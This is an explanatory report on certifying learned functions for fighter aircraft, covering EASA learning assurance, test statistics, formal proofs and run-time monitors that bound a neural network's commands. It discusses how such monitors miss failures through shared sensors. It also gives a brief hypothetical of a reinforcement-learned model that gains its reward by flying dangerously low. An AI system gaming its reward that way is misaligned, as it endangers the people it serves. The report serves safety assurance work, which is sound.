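EASA instead wants tests to cover the requirements and all pairs of operating parameters. Six parameters divided into five bands each give 375 pairs of bands. Such tests would probably expose the error in the example, which depends on nearness and closing speed. They could miss an error that occurs only at a particular combination of nearness, closing speed and altitude.

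### Repeatable but hard to predict

EASA defines predictability separately from determinism, as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state in quantitative terms. Lack of information or excessive complexity can limit predictability. The Military Aviation Authority now names the "unpredictability" of AI as one reason an applicant may be unable to show compliance.

Exhaustive testing is infeasible for complex conventional software too, but engineers can reason about the cases they leave untested. If a warning should sound below 500 feet, they test it at 499 and 501 feet and read the code to check that nothing special happens at 300. They can't read a network's weights that way, and they can't test every input instead. Testing every combination of just ten values for each of the threat scorer's 20 inputs would take more than 3 million years at a million tests a second.

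EASA's stability objective closes part of the gap between test points. A model is stable if a small change in its input, less than δ, changes its output by less than a chosen ε:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

The faulty version of the small network does well on this measure, since its score changes by at most 0.08 if both inputs are off by 0.01. It is deterministic and fairly stable, but it still gives the wrong answer for the aircraft on the fighter's tail.

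Repeatability makes such an error easier to study once someone has found it, because engineers can reproduce it. But it also means that every fighter in the fleet will make the same error in the same situation. A second computer running the same model would make it too, so duplicate computers protect against a broken processor but not against an error in the learned function. For that, the applicant needs either evidence about the function itself or a safeguard that does not use the same model.

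## What evidence can show that a trained network is fit for use?

Tests on representative data can show, with a stated level of confidence, that a network's error rate is below some limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 tests without an error are enough. To show by testing alone that a system meets the civil limit for catastrophic failures, developers would need 3 billion flight hours. Learning assurance therefore adds evidence about the data, the training and the installation. The developers of function (b), which recommends a manoeuvre, could produce much of this evidence. But the function's worst advice can destroy the aircraft, and under Issue 02, EASA does not yet accept learned components at the assurance levels that outcome requires.

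### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the software, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. For learned components, EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, developers collect data, train a model and test it. In the second, they turn the finished model into software for the aircraft's computer and test it again.

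Suppose that (b) uses a network with about 5,000 parameters that scores eight manoeuvres and displays the highest-scoring one. Its developers have recordings of many practice engagements, and experienced pilots have marked the best manoeuvre at each moment. The developers use supervised learning because Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning.

### Requirements and data

The developers first turn the aircraft's safety requirements into requirements for the network. One might be that no more than 1 recommendation in 1,000 would take the fighter below 500 feet. They also define the network's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it has to work, and the quality that the data must have. If they later find that the network needs a radar update every half second, they must give this as a new requirement to the engineers who assess the whole system, because slower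 updates would now be a hazard.

EASA suggests checking whether the recordings cover the domain by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Six parameters with five bands each give 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. A million examples would average 64 per box, but practice flights tend to cluster at safe heights and ordinary speeds, so the boxes for low, fast engagements might be nearly empty. The developers can add synthetic examples there. For the test data, EASA would ideally like real recordings, supplemented by synthetic data where appropriate, such as at the edge of the flight envelope.

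Filling every box equally would make the data complete but not representative, because engagements occur more often in some boxes than in others. The average error over such a set is a poor estimate of the error rate in service unless the developers weight each box by how often engagements occur in it.

The EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project examined how to measure these qualities and found that developers have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement. One method compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots it, so that gaps appear as empty areas. Another compares two data sets sample by sample, for example to check whether the test data resembles the training data. None of these methods gives a single completeness score that an authority could put in a rule.

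Labels are a bigger problem for (b) than for most civil applications. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a camera image contains an aircraft, but two fighter pilots may well disagree about the best turn. If 1% of the labels in the test data are wrong, a perfect network will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. And if the pilots who label the data all have the same bad habit, a network that copies it will get a perfect score.

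The developers then divide the examples into three sets. They train on the first, use the second to compare candidate models, and keep the third for the final test. EASA expects the test set of a safety-related application to share no data points with the other two. This rule is too weak for (b), because two moments a tenth of a second apart in the same engagement are different data points but almost identical. The developers should keep all the data from each engagement in one set. If the network fails the final test and they retrain it, they may need a new test set, since they have used the old one to improve the model.

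### Training and the generalisation gap

Before training, the developers have to choose the type of model, the training algorithm and the penalty for errors, and explain how the penalty relates to the performance they need. A penalty that treats all wrong manoeuvres alike would be a bad choice for (b), because a slightly wide turn is much less harmful than one that crashes the aircraft.

A network can do well on its training examples by memorising their peculiarities. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error on those examples and its error in operation. EASA wants applicants to put a number on the largest gap they expect, and it gives a classic formula from statistical learning theory. With probability 1 − δ, the gap G is smaller than

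√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how varied the patterns are that this type of model can fit. For neural networks, d typically grows with the number of parameters. Taking d = 5,000, N = 1 million and δ = 0.05 gives a gap of up to 17 percentage points. A network that was wrong on 0.1% of its training examples could, as far as this formula can guarantee, be wrong 17% of the time in service. To bring the guaranteed gap down to 0.1 percentage points, the developers would need about 87 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, a conclusion it draws from a study with the Swiss company Daedalean.

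A separate test set gives a much tighter bound, because the model's complexity no longer matters once the model is fixed. A million independent test examples would limit the difference between the measured error and the true error to about 0.12 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But the developers need these examples in addition to the training data. Both bounds assume that operational data comes from the same distribution as the examples, and neither holds if the enemy starts flying differently.

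### How many tests are enough?

The simplest bound applies when the network makes no errors at all in the test. The formula used earlier for equivalent performance limits the chance that a network with failure rate p passes n independent tests in a row to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

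p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 3,000. The same reasoning works for flight hours. At a rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. The last column below assumes the same fleet as earlier, 100 fighters that each fly 200 hours a year.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet to fly them |
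|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour (major) | 300,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 10 million per hour (hazardous) | 30 million | 1,500 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 150,000 years |

The rule requires the tests to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 300 engagements with ten slight variations of each, and the network tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests and support only a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. The tests must also be representative, and the error rate can be high in one region even when the average is low. If the developers run 64 tests in a box and find no errors, they can claim only that the error rate in that box is below about 5%.

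Nobody can test conventional software for 3 billion hours either, but authorities accept it because its developers followed a strict process that lets a reviewer trace every line of code to a requirement. The argument for learning assurance is that a similarly strict process for data and training can make up for the missing test hours. Such a process is less convincing evidence for a network, because a reviewer can't work out from good records of the data what the network will do in an untested case.

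### Robustness and formal proof

EASA wants evidence of robustness in adverse conditions as well as stability under small disturbances. To test the robustness of (b), the developers would try extreme but possible engagements, inputs from outside the operational design domain, and "adversarial" inputs designed to make the network fail. An optimisation program can search for the smallest change in a track that turns good advice into bad. The developers can add these cases to the training data and retrain the network, but they would then have a new model to verify.

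Tests only sample the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a given range. The best-known proofs about aviation networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

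In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of these networks. Each hidden unit outputs either zero or the sum of its inputs. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a solver can check whether any input in the range breaks the property. With 300 hidden units there are too many combinations to try, so Reluplex settles a unit's state only when the search requires it. For nearly all of the networks, the team proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input for which one network broke a property it should have had.

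Later tools can handle much larger networks. In 2022 the annual competition for neural network verifiers included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But for a network of that size, the tools prove only that tiny changes to one particular image do not alter the answer. What they can prove therefore depends at least as much on the range of inputs as on the number of parameters. In Issue 02 EASA calls formal methods promising but apparently limited to such local evaluations. The ACAS Xu results suggest this is too pessimistic for very small networks with few inputs.

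A network with 5,000 parameters is smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 each, but it may need 20 inputs instead of five, which could make a proof over wide ranges of those inputs slow or impossible. The developers could probably still prove a rule such as "never recommends a descending turn below 1,000 feet", but not that the network recommends the right turn, because nobody can write a formula for which turn is right. The ACAS Xu researchers could compare each network with the table it was meant to reproduce, but no such table exists for air combat.

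### Development explainability

Unlike the explanations for pilots discussed earlier, development explainability is for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, who have more time and need more detail. EASA wants it to clarify how inputs lead to outputs, reveal bias that remains in the model and help rule out unintended behaviour. The agency concedes that the W-shaped process alone may not make a neural network transparent enough.

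Some methods explain the model as a whole and others explain a single output. Suppose most of the practice engagements for (b) took place at a range with restricted airspace to the east, so the pilots usually turned west. The network might learn a bias toward turning west, and a test set from the same range would not expose it. An engineer who rotated the compass heading and changed nothing else about the engagement would see the advice change for no good reason.

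The methods that EASA gives as illustrations, such as maps of the pixels that influenced a decision, mainly suit image recognition. They can help to find a fault, but plausible explanations are weak evidence that the network has no other faults.

### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

The developers now freeze the model and remove the parts used only for training. They may also convert it to another file format or simplify its arithmetic. EASA expects them to identify each step and confirm that it keeps the model's behaviour within the agreed tolerances. DO-178C then applies to the software that runs the model, as it does to other avionics software.

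Verification starts again on the installed version. The developers repeat the performance test with the same test data, then the stability and robustness tests, and explain any differences from the earlier results. They then test the component on the aircraft's type of computer, and after that connected to the surrounding systems, including the sensors. This last test could expose faults that no data set contains. For example, if the radar delivers its tracks 0.2 seconds later than the recordings did, (b) will give good advice for a situation that has already changed.

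Finally, the developers check the verification itself by confirming that the tests cover every requirement and that the test data covers the whole operational design domain.

EASA (2024) reports that the MLEAP consortium proposed a development pipeline as a practical version of the W-shaped process. The project also studied guarantees of generalisation and robustness. Issue 02 uses only the project's first findings, and EASA's suggested methods for generalisation and robustness are still to be refined with later results.

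### The unfinished industry standard

The process standard that the British notice lists will appear as EUROCAE ED-324 and SAE ARP6983. It would fill the gap between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, goes no higher than development assurance level C, and leaves out human factors and information security.

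The first SAE ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but the standard was still under development that month, according to EUROCAE (2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026 as the target.

The limit at level C is a serious obstacle for (b). It seems prudent to give the pilot's check no credit under missile attack, and (b) then needs level A. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B as well, and will not lower the level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. A manufacturer could therefore complete every step of the W for (b) and still have no accepted route to approval.

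Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe a disagreement between the regulators. EASA is mainly worried that the standard will come too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of the data, and then show that the installed system meets them. For (b) the FAA has the better argument, because developers could follow the process flawlessly and still use labels that all reflect the same tactical mistake. However, measurements of the finished model would depend on the same labels, so the authority would also need evidence that doesn't, such as the outcomes of engagements flown with and without the advice.

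ED-324 will not cover reinforcement learning until its second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in June 2027. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 addresses the technique, but it is only a draft.

The gap mostly affects the first V of the W. In reinforcement learning there are no labelled examples to check and divide into three sets, because the model generates its own experience as it flies. Each change to the model changes the situations it gets into, so data from early in training no longer represents what the finished model will meet. The developers would have to justify the reward instead of the labels. If the reward counts only missiles evaded, the model may learn to evade them by flying dangerously low.

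The final tests carry over much better, because the rule of three and formal proofs both apply to a frozen model however the developers trained it.

A manufacturer might try to avoid the gap by training one model with reinforcement learning, using it to label a million engagements, and training a second model on those labels. The second model would be frozen and trained by supervised learning, which seems to fit the scope of the first issue. But EASA requires evidence that the labels are right, and these would come from a model that the standard does not cover.

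### Safety cases and overarching properties

AMLAS, the University of York method that the British authority lists, arranges evidence as an argument. Its six stages are defining the network's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verifying and deploying. Each stage has a pattern of claims that developers fill in with their own evidence. For (b), a claim that the recommendations keep the fighter above 500 feet would depend on further claims about the data, the tests and the installed software. The stages resemble those of the W, so much of the same evidence would serve for both. AMLAS makes it clearer why a test result matters, and its form suits the System Safety Case that the British authority already requires.

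The "overarching properties", which grew out of work by the FAA, NASA and industry, leave developers much more freedom. An applicant has to show three things, with whatever evidence is convincing:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is what people actually want from the system.
- Correctness: the system does what the specification describes, in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the specification does not require is harmless.

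This approach works for any technology, but an authority has to judge each argument from scratch. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Researchers who tried the approach on ADIMA, an automated system for peripheral detection, found several defeaters in its machine learning. ADIMA had met key EASA objectives, although many others did not apply because of its human-centred design.

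For (b), the most damaging defeater probably concerns intent. The only specification of a good manoeuvre is the set of choices pilots marked, and those pilots may have been wrong or have disagreed. The same doubt would arise in the AMLAS stages for safety requirements and data. Innocuity is also difficult to show, because nobody can identify the part of a network that the specification doesn't need.

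### Has any authority certified a learned function?

In October 2025 AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation. The leading candidate was PilotEye, a Daedalean system that detects other aircraft in camera images. AIN (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA were working together on PilotEye and a helicopter version, both of which were to meet level C. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be certified first, followed by traffic detection.

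EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic detection system might be certified in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. It is unclear whether this has happened.

A smaller step in the United States is closer to (b). Collins Aerospace developed a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the crew, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA has approved a paper setting out how the company can show compliance. That approval covers the method, not a finished product.

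Like (b), the Collins network only gives advice, but the regulator and the company deliberately chose a function at level D, where a bad recommendation does little harm and the crew has time to question it. The older algorithm can also supply the right answer for any test case, as the table did for ACAS Xu. A camera system like PilotEye has no such algorithm, but people can check whether there was really an aircraft in the picture. The developers of (b) have neither kind of reference, so experience with these civil products will help them with the process more than with checking whether the advice is right.

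## Can a conventional monitor keep a learned function safe?

A conventional monitor can keep a learned function within limits that engineers can measure, such as a minimum altitude. It has to act while recovery is still possible, and it must not depend on the same faulty sensor as the function it checks. It can't establish that a tactical recommendation is good, because nobody has a rule for judging that.

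In a technique called run-time assurance, the monitor checks whether each command from the learned function, or the flight path it would produce, stays within a set of safe states. If it doesn't, a switch disconnects the learned function and a simple, verified backup flies the aircraft. Most of the safety evidence then concerns the monitor, the switch and the backup, which developers can write and verify by the usual methods.

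### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that researchers described the Simplex architecture for control systems in 1998 and that Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, high-assurance controller protects it. Sha called this using "simplicity to control complexity". Simplex switches outright from one controller to the other. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes some newer designs that change the command gradually as the aircraft nears a limit.

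The standards organisation ASTM set out the approach in F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft but may apply to parts of crewed ones. It places four assured components around the unassured "complex function":

- The input manager checks incoming data for range and consistency.
- The safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft will leave the safe state.
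- The switch selects whose commands reach the aircraft.
- One or more recovery functions supply the backup commands.

ASTM defines two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the system has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, and the space between them has to allow for detection, switching and recovery. The designer must also restrict the system to conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can correct it. If the monitor works in dives of up to 60° but the recovery function works only up to 45°, the system must be limited to dives of up to 45°.

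The complex function can be a person rather than software. ASTM's worked example is a ground-collision avoidance system of the kind fitted to F-16s, in which the pilot is the complex function.

### A dive towards the ground

Suppose function (c) is flying a descending turn over flat ground, and the fighter must stay above 500 feet. It is diving at 30° at 600 feet per second (about 355 knots), so it sinks 300 feet every second. The backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Detecting the problem, switching to the backup, rolling level and reaching 5 g take 1.5 seconds, during which the fighter loses 450 feet.

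The pull-up itself also costs height. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a simplified model of an F-16 with these equations for wings-level flight:

dH/dt = V · sin θ

dθ/dt = (g/V) · (N − cos θ)

H is altitude, V speed, θ the angle of the flight path, g the acceleration due to gravity and N the load factor, here 5. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating from a dive angle γ to level flight, at constant speed and load factor, gives

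height lost = (V²/g) · ln[(N − cos γ)/(N − 1)]

For the 30° dive this is about 370 feet. The monitor therefore has to trigger at 500 + 450 + 370 = 1,320 feet.

| Dive angle | Sink rate (feet per second) | Lost during the delay (feet) | Lost in the pull-up (feet) | Trigger altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 104 | 160 | 40 | 700 |
| 30° | 300 | 450 | 370 | 1,320 |
| 60° | 520 | 780 | 1,320 | 2,600 |

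The monitor has to recalculate this threshold continuously, since a fixed one at 1,320 feet would be far too low for a 60° dive. If the delay in the 30° dive were 2.5 seconds instead of 1.5, the fighter would level off at 200 feet. The learned function could also steepen the dive during the delay, so a careful designer would add a margin for the worst command it could give then.

Every such margin makes unnecessary interventions more likely. A learned function that was going to pull 7 g, and took half a second to reach it, could begin the pull at about 900 feet and still stay above 500, but the monitor would already have taken over at 1,320 feet.

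### Why two small error rates don't simply multiply

The chance of an unsafe result is

P(unsafe result) = P(unsafe command) × P(monitor misses it, given an unsafe command)

The monitor's average miss rate cannot replace the last term if the same circumstances mislead both the learned function and the monitor. Suppose the altimeter reads 900 feet too high in 1 of every 10,000 manoeuvres. The learned function then commands an unsafe descent half the time, and the monitor, which uses the same altimeter, misses all of these commands. In other manoeuvres, the monitor misses 1 unsafe command in 10,000. Overall, the learned function gives an unsafe command in 1 of every 1,000 manoeuvres, and the monitor would miss an unsafe command, if one were given, in 2 of every 10,000 manoeuvres.

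The altimeter error alone leads to an unsafe result in 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 of manoeuvres, or 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the averages gives 0.001 × 0.0002, or 1 in 5 million. The true risk is 250 times that estimate because the monitor misses 5% of the unsafe commands that actually occur.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general reason. Some situations are harder than others, so a failure in one channel makes a failure in the other more likely. They propose a different calculation for a monitor so simple that it might contain no relevant faults at all:

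rate of unsafe failures ≤ M + F × P

F is the failure rate of the monitored function, and P is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. F can be multiplied by P because P is a probability, not a second failure rate. M is the rate of failures caused by anything the function and the monitor share, such as a sensor. If F is 1 in 1,000 per hour and P is 1 in 1,000, their product is 1 in a million per hour. If M is 1 in 100,000 per hour, it is ten times that product, so adding a separate source of altitude would help, while improving the monitor would make little difference.

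Developers could instead try to measure the miss rate directly, but they would need many failures to do so. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example with 100,000 images, of which about 200 cause safety-related failures. A detector that catches 85 of them has a measured detection rate of about 43%, but developers can claim a rate of only about 30% with 99.99% confidence. For function (c), the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 unsafe commands without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. At the rate assumed above, the learned function would need 3 million manoeuvres to produce that many. Developers can feed artificial unsafe commands to the monitor much more easily, but if the sensor data in those tests is correct, they will never discover the altimeter problem.

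### Where the assurance burden goes

EASA does not, for now, accept learned components at levels A and B, but run-time assurance offers a way around this for the manoeuvring functions. Nagarajan and colleagues, some of whom worked on the standard, explain that the monitor, switch and backup must have the level that the monitored function would have needed. For function (d), they would be at level A, and the applicant could argue for a lower level for the trained model.

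The authority decides how much lower. Outside aviation, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that under the industrial standard IEC 61508, a learned component can count as unrelated to safety if its monitor is sufficiently independent. The monitor then takes on the component's whole integrity requirement. The British military authority is more cautious in recommending monitors as a way to reduce the criticality of AI.

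Any reduction in evidence should apply only to the hazards the monitor covers. The ground monitor justifies less evidence about flying too low, but it does not prevent a collision with another fighter in the formation. The quality of the learned function still matters, because F remains in the formula. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

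### A flight test on a modified F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested a gradual filter, Guardrails, on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now, and calculates the smallest safety margin, h, along that path. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

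Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has control. The constant β sets how abruptly control passes between them.

Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to break limits on load factor, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on the correct side of a geofence, a boundary that exists only in software. But the load factor went past its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed.

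Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by giving the pilot less control near the floor, but chose not to.

This is good evidence that such a filter can work on a fighter, but certification would need much more. The filter supervised a human, so the flights did not test it against a learned function's mistakes. Even if the 14 test points were independent and all successful, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, with 95% confidence. Singletary also runs a company that develops safety technology for autonomous systems.

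### When the monitor intervenes wrongly

A monitor that intervenes unnecessarily can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as its designers specified. A fighter can roll much faster than 40 degrees per second in normal flight, so limits taken from civil aircraft would be a poor starting point for its monitor.

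In combat, the backup also has to be safe against the enemy. A wings-level pull-up avoids the ground but may make the fighter an easier target. Suppose the monitor for (d) wrongly interrupts 1 in 200 evasive turns, and a missile hits the fighter in a tenth of those cases. Those interruptions lose 500 aircraft per million turns. If the learned function would otherwise fly into the ground in 1 of 1,000 turns and the monitor catches 95% of these, it saves 950 aircraft per million turns, so it is worth having. If it wrongly interrupted 1 turn in 100, the interruptions would lose 1,000 aircraft, more than the monitor saved.

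ASTM recommends that designers set the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth. For (d), the acceptable rate would depend on how often an interrupted turn leads to a hit, so engineers could not set it from flight mechanics alone.

### Why the same method fails for an intercept

A monitor needs a quantity it can measure, a limit that separates safe from unsafe, and a response that improves the situation. Altitude, load factor and the separation between aircraft all meet these requirements. For function (b), which only gives advice, the monitor could predict the recommended flight path and withhold the advice if the path goes below 500 feet, since missing advice is usually much less serious than misleading advice.

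Now suppose (b) recommends an intercept, a course that brings the fighter into position to attack another aircraft. The course may respect every altitude and load limit and still lead the fighter towards a decoy while a second enemy approaches from behind. No instrument measures whether an intercept is sound, because that depends on what the enemy does next, what the rest of the formation is doing and how much risk the mission justifies. There is no verified backup either, since turning away could be worse.

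*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in a driving simulation that monitoring the vehicle's safety was not enough to keep its mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty. It proposes validating the commands themselves. In that simulation, the commands set a target lane and speed. Designers can specify which lanes and speeds are admissible, but they cannot specify most of what makes an intercept good or bad.

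Learned perception has a similar problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images. One monitor used simple rules to check the aircraft's position and attitude. It could not detect images that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial fog, because neither change affected position or attitude. Two other monitors looked for unusual images and unusual values inside the network, but they learned what was normal from the training data. An applicant who used them would have to justify the monitors' learned limits as well as the learned function.

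### What partial checks can contribute

Some bad intercepts break a rule that conventional software can check. Fuel is the easiest case. If the fighter has 6,000 pounds of fuel and needs 2,500 for the intercept, 2,800 to get home and 1,000 in reserve, the total is 6,300, so the monitor can reject the advice.

Designers still have to choose the right quantity to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby discuss an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby argue that monitoring how the fuel was distributed would have given a much earlier warning. For the fighter, the useful quantity is the fuel it will have left after the intercept, which can't be read from a gauge showing 6,000 pounds.

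A geofence can keep recommended courses out of neutral airspace or away from a known missile site, but it does not check whether a course inside the permitted area makes sense.

A conventional monitor comes closest to checking tactics when it uses a table of missile ranges. The table might list an enemy missile's range as 40 kilometres against an approaching fighter and 15 against one flying away, and the monitor could flag any course that enters that range. But the check depends on identifying the enemy aircraft and on intelligence about its missile. If the real range against an approaching fighter is 50 kilometres, the monitor will pass courses that are already too close. A fighter whose own missile reaches 30 kilometres also has to enter the enemy's range to use it, so the monitor should warn the pilot but leave the advice on the display.

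Littlewood and Rushby distinguish faults in a monitor from the fidelity of the property it monitors, meaning how well that property indicates the event of interest. Altitude is a high-fidelity indicator of hitting flat ground, but missile range is a much weaker indicator of a bad intercept, and better software cannot change that. If 1 in 100 recommended intercepts is unsound and a fifth of those break a fuel, boundary or range rule, a perfect monitor for all three rules would still miss 8 unsound intercepts in every 1,000 recommended.

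## When can the pilot override the automation, and it the pilot?

Pilots can override most cockpit automation, but some protections override the pilot, usually because the pilot's command could damage the aircraft or the pilot may be unconscious. "The pilot can always override" is too vague to certify. The pilot must be able to interrupt function (c), which flies a manoeuvre the pilot has accepted, at any point until the manoeuvre ends. Function (d), which acts unless the pilot stops it, must also be safe when the pilot can't respond in time. The F-16's ground-collision system is a successful example of automation that acts without waiting for the pilot. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the best-documented case of designers expecting too much of pilots.

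### Hard and soft protection

Hard protection keeps the aircraft within a limit whatever the pilot does with the normal controls. Airbus fly-by-wire airliners have it in "normal law", the control rules that apply while the main sensors and computers work. With the flaps up, the computers limit the aircraft to 2.5 g and 67° of bank. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to prevent a stall. A pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets the tightest pull-up those limits allow.

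Soft protection resists the pilot's input, but the pilot can override it. On Boeing's 777, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond about 35°, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

Fighters such as the Eurofighter Typhoon have hard protection, called "carefree handling". The pilot can pull the stick fully back while watching the opponent, and the computers keep the aircraft in the tightest safe turn. The older F/A-18 Hornet uses a compromise. Its limiter normally stops at 7.5 g, but a pilot who presses a paddle switch with the stick almost fully back can pull a third more, about 10 g.

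The main argument for hard protection is that it lets pilots react faster. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain can pull fully back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. The main argument for soft protection is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice the structure's design limit. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made that recovery too slow, though a hard bank limit would probably have prevented the dive.

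Near Bilbao in November 2014, the Airbus stall protection on a Lufthansa A321 lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at the same value during the climb, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct, because it disagreed with them. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by holding the sidestick back. They had to keep holding it until they disabled the protection by switching off an air-data unit.

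Soft protection failed in the opposite way on Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed 50 people. The Bombardier Q400 did not have fly-by-wire, but it had a stick pusher, which moves the control column forward in a stall. The captain pulled back against it each time it operated.

Hard protection is therefore dangerous when the sensors are wrong, and soft protection is dangerous when the pilot makes a mistake. A fighter with an assistant can treat the pilot's commands differently from the assistant's. The ground monitor described earlier could be hard for the learned function, always blocking its commands below the trigger altitude, and soft for the pilot, who may have a reason to fly lower.

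### Auto GCAS: automation that acts first

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is conventional software that protects fighters whose pilots are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012), it continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile from an onboard database. When the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. A disoriented pilot can also start the recovery with a switch.

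Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that before this system, the F-16 had six others that only warned the pilot. They were less successful because unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and conscious ones often received them too early and learned to ignore them or switch them off.

In the ground monitor's example of a 30° dive, the automatic recovery had to begin at 1,320 feet. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to notice a warning and respond would need the warning 900 feet higher, at 2,220 feet, to act before that recovery begins. Pilots often fly lower than that on purpose, so they would hear many warnings they didn't need.

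The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the introduction to an open-source version for other aircraft, ranks avoiding the ground third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and then not interfering with the pilot. If the system can't verify the aircraft's attitude, it inhibits itself, because a recovery based on false data could pull the aircraft into the ground.

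Pilots originally wanted unlimited power to override the system. Mark Skoog, an engineer on the F-16 test programme quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, said the team changed its mind because aircraft lost hundreds of feet of extra altitude when pilots overrode the system for 0.3 seconds in flight tests. In the 30° dive, a 0.3-second delay would lose only 90 feet by itself, but a push in the wrong direction also steepens the dive. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery on the test aircraft. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, and could deliberately end the recovery with a paddle switch on the stick or a push of 19 pounds, but small, possibly accidental inputs could not override it.

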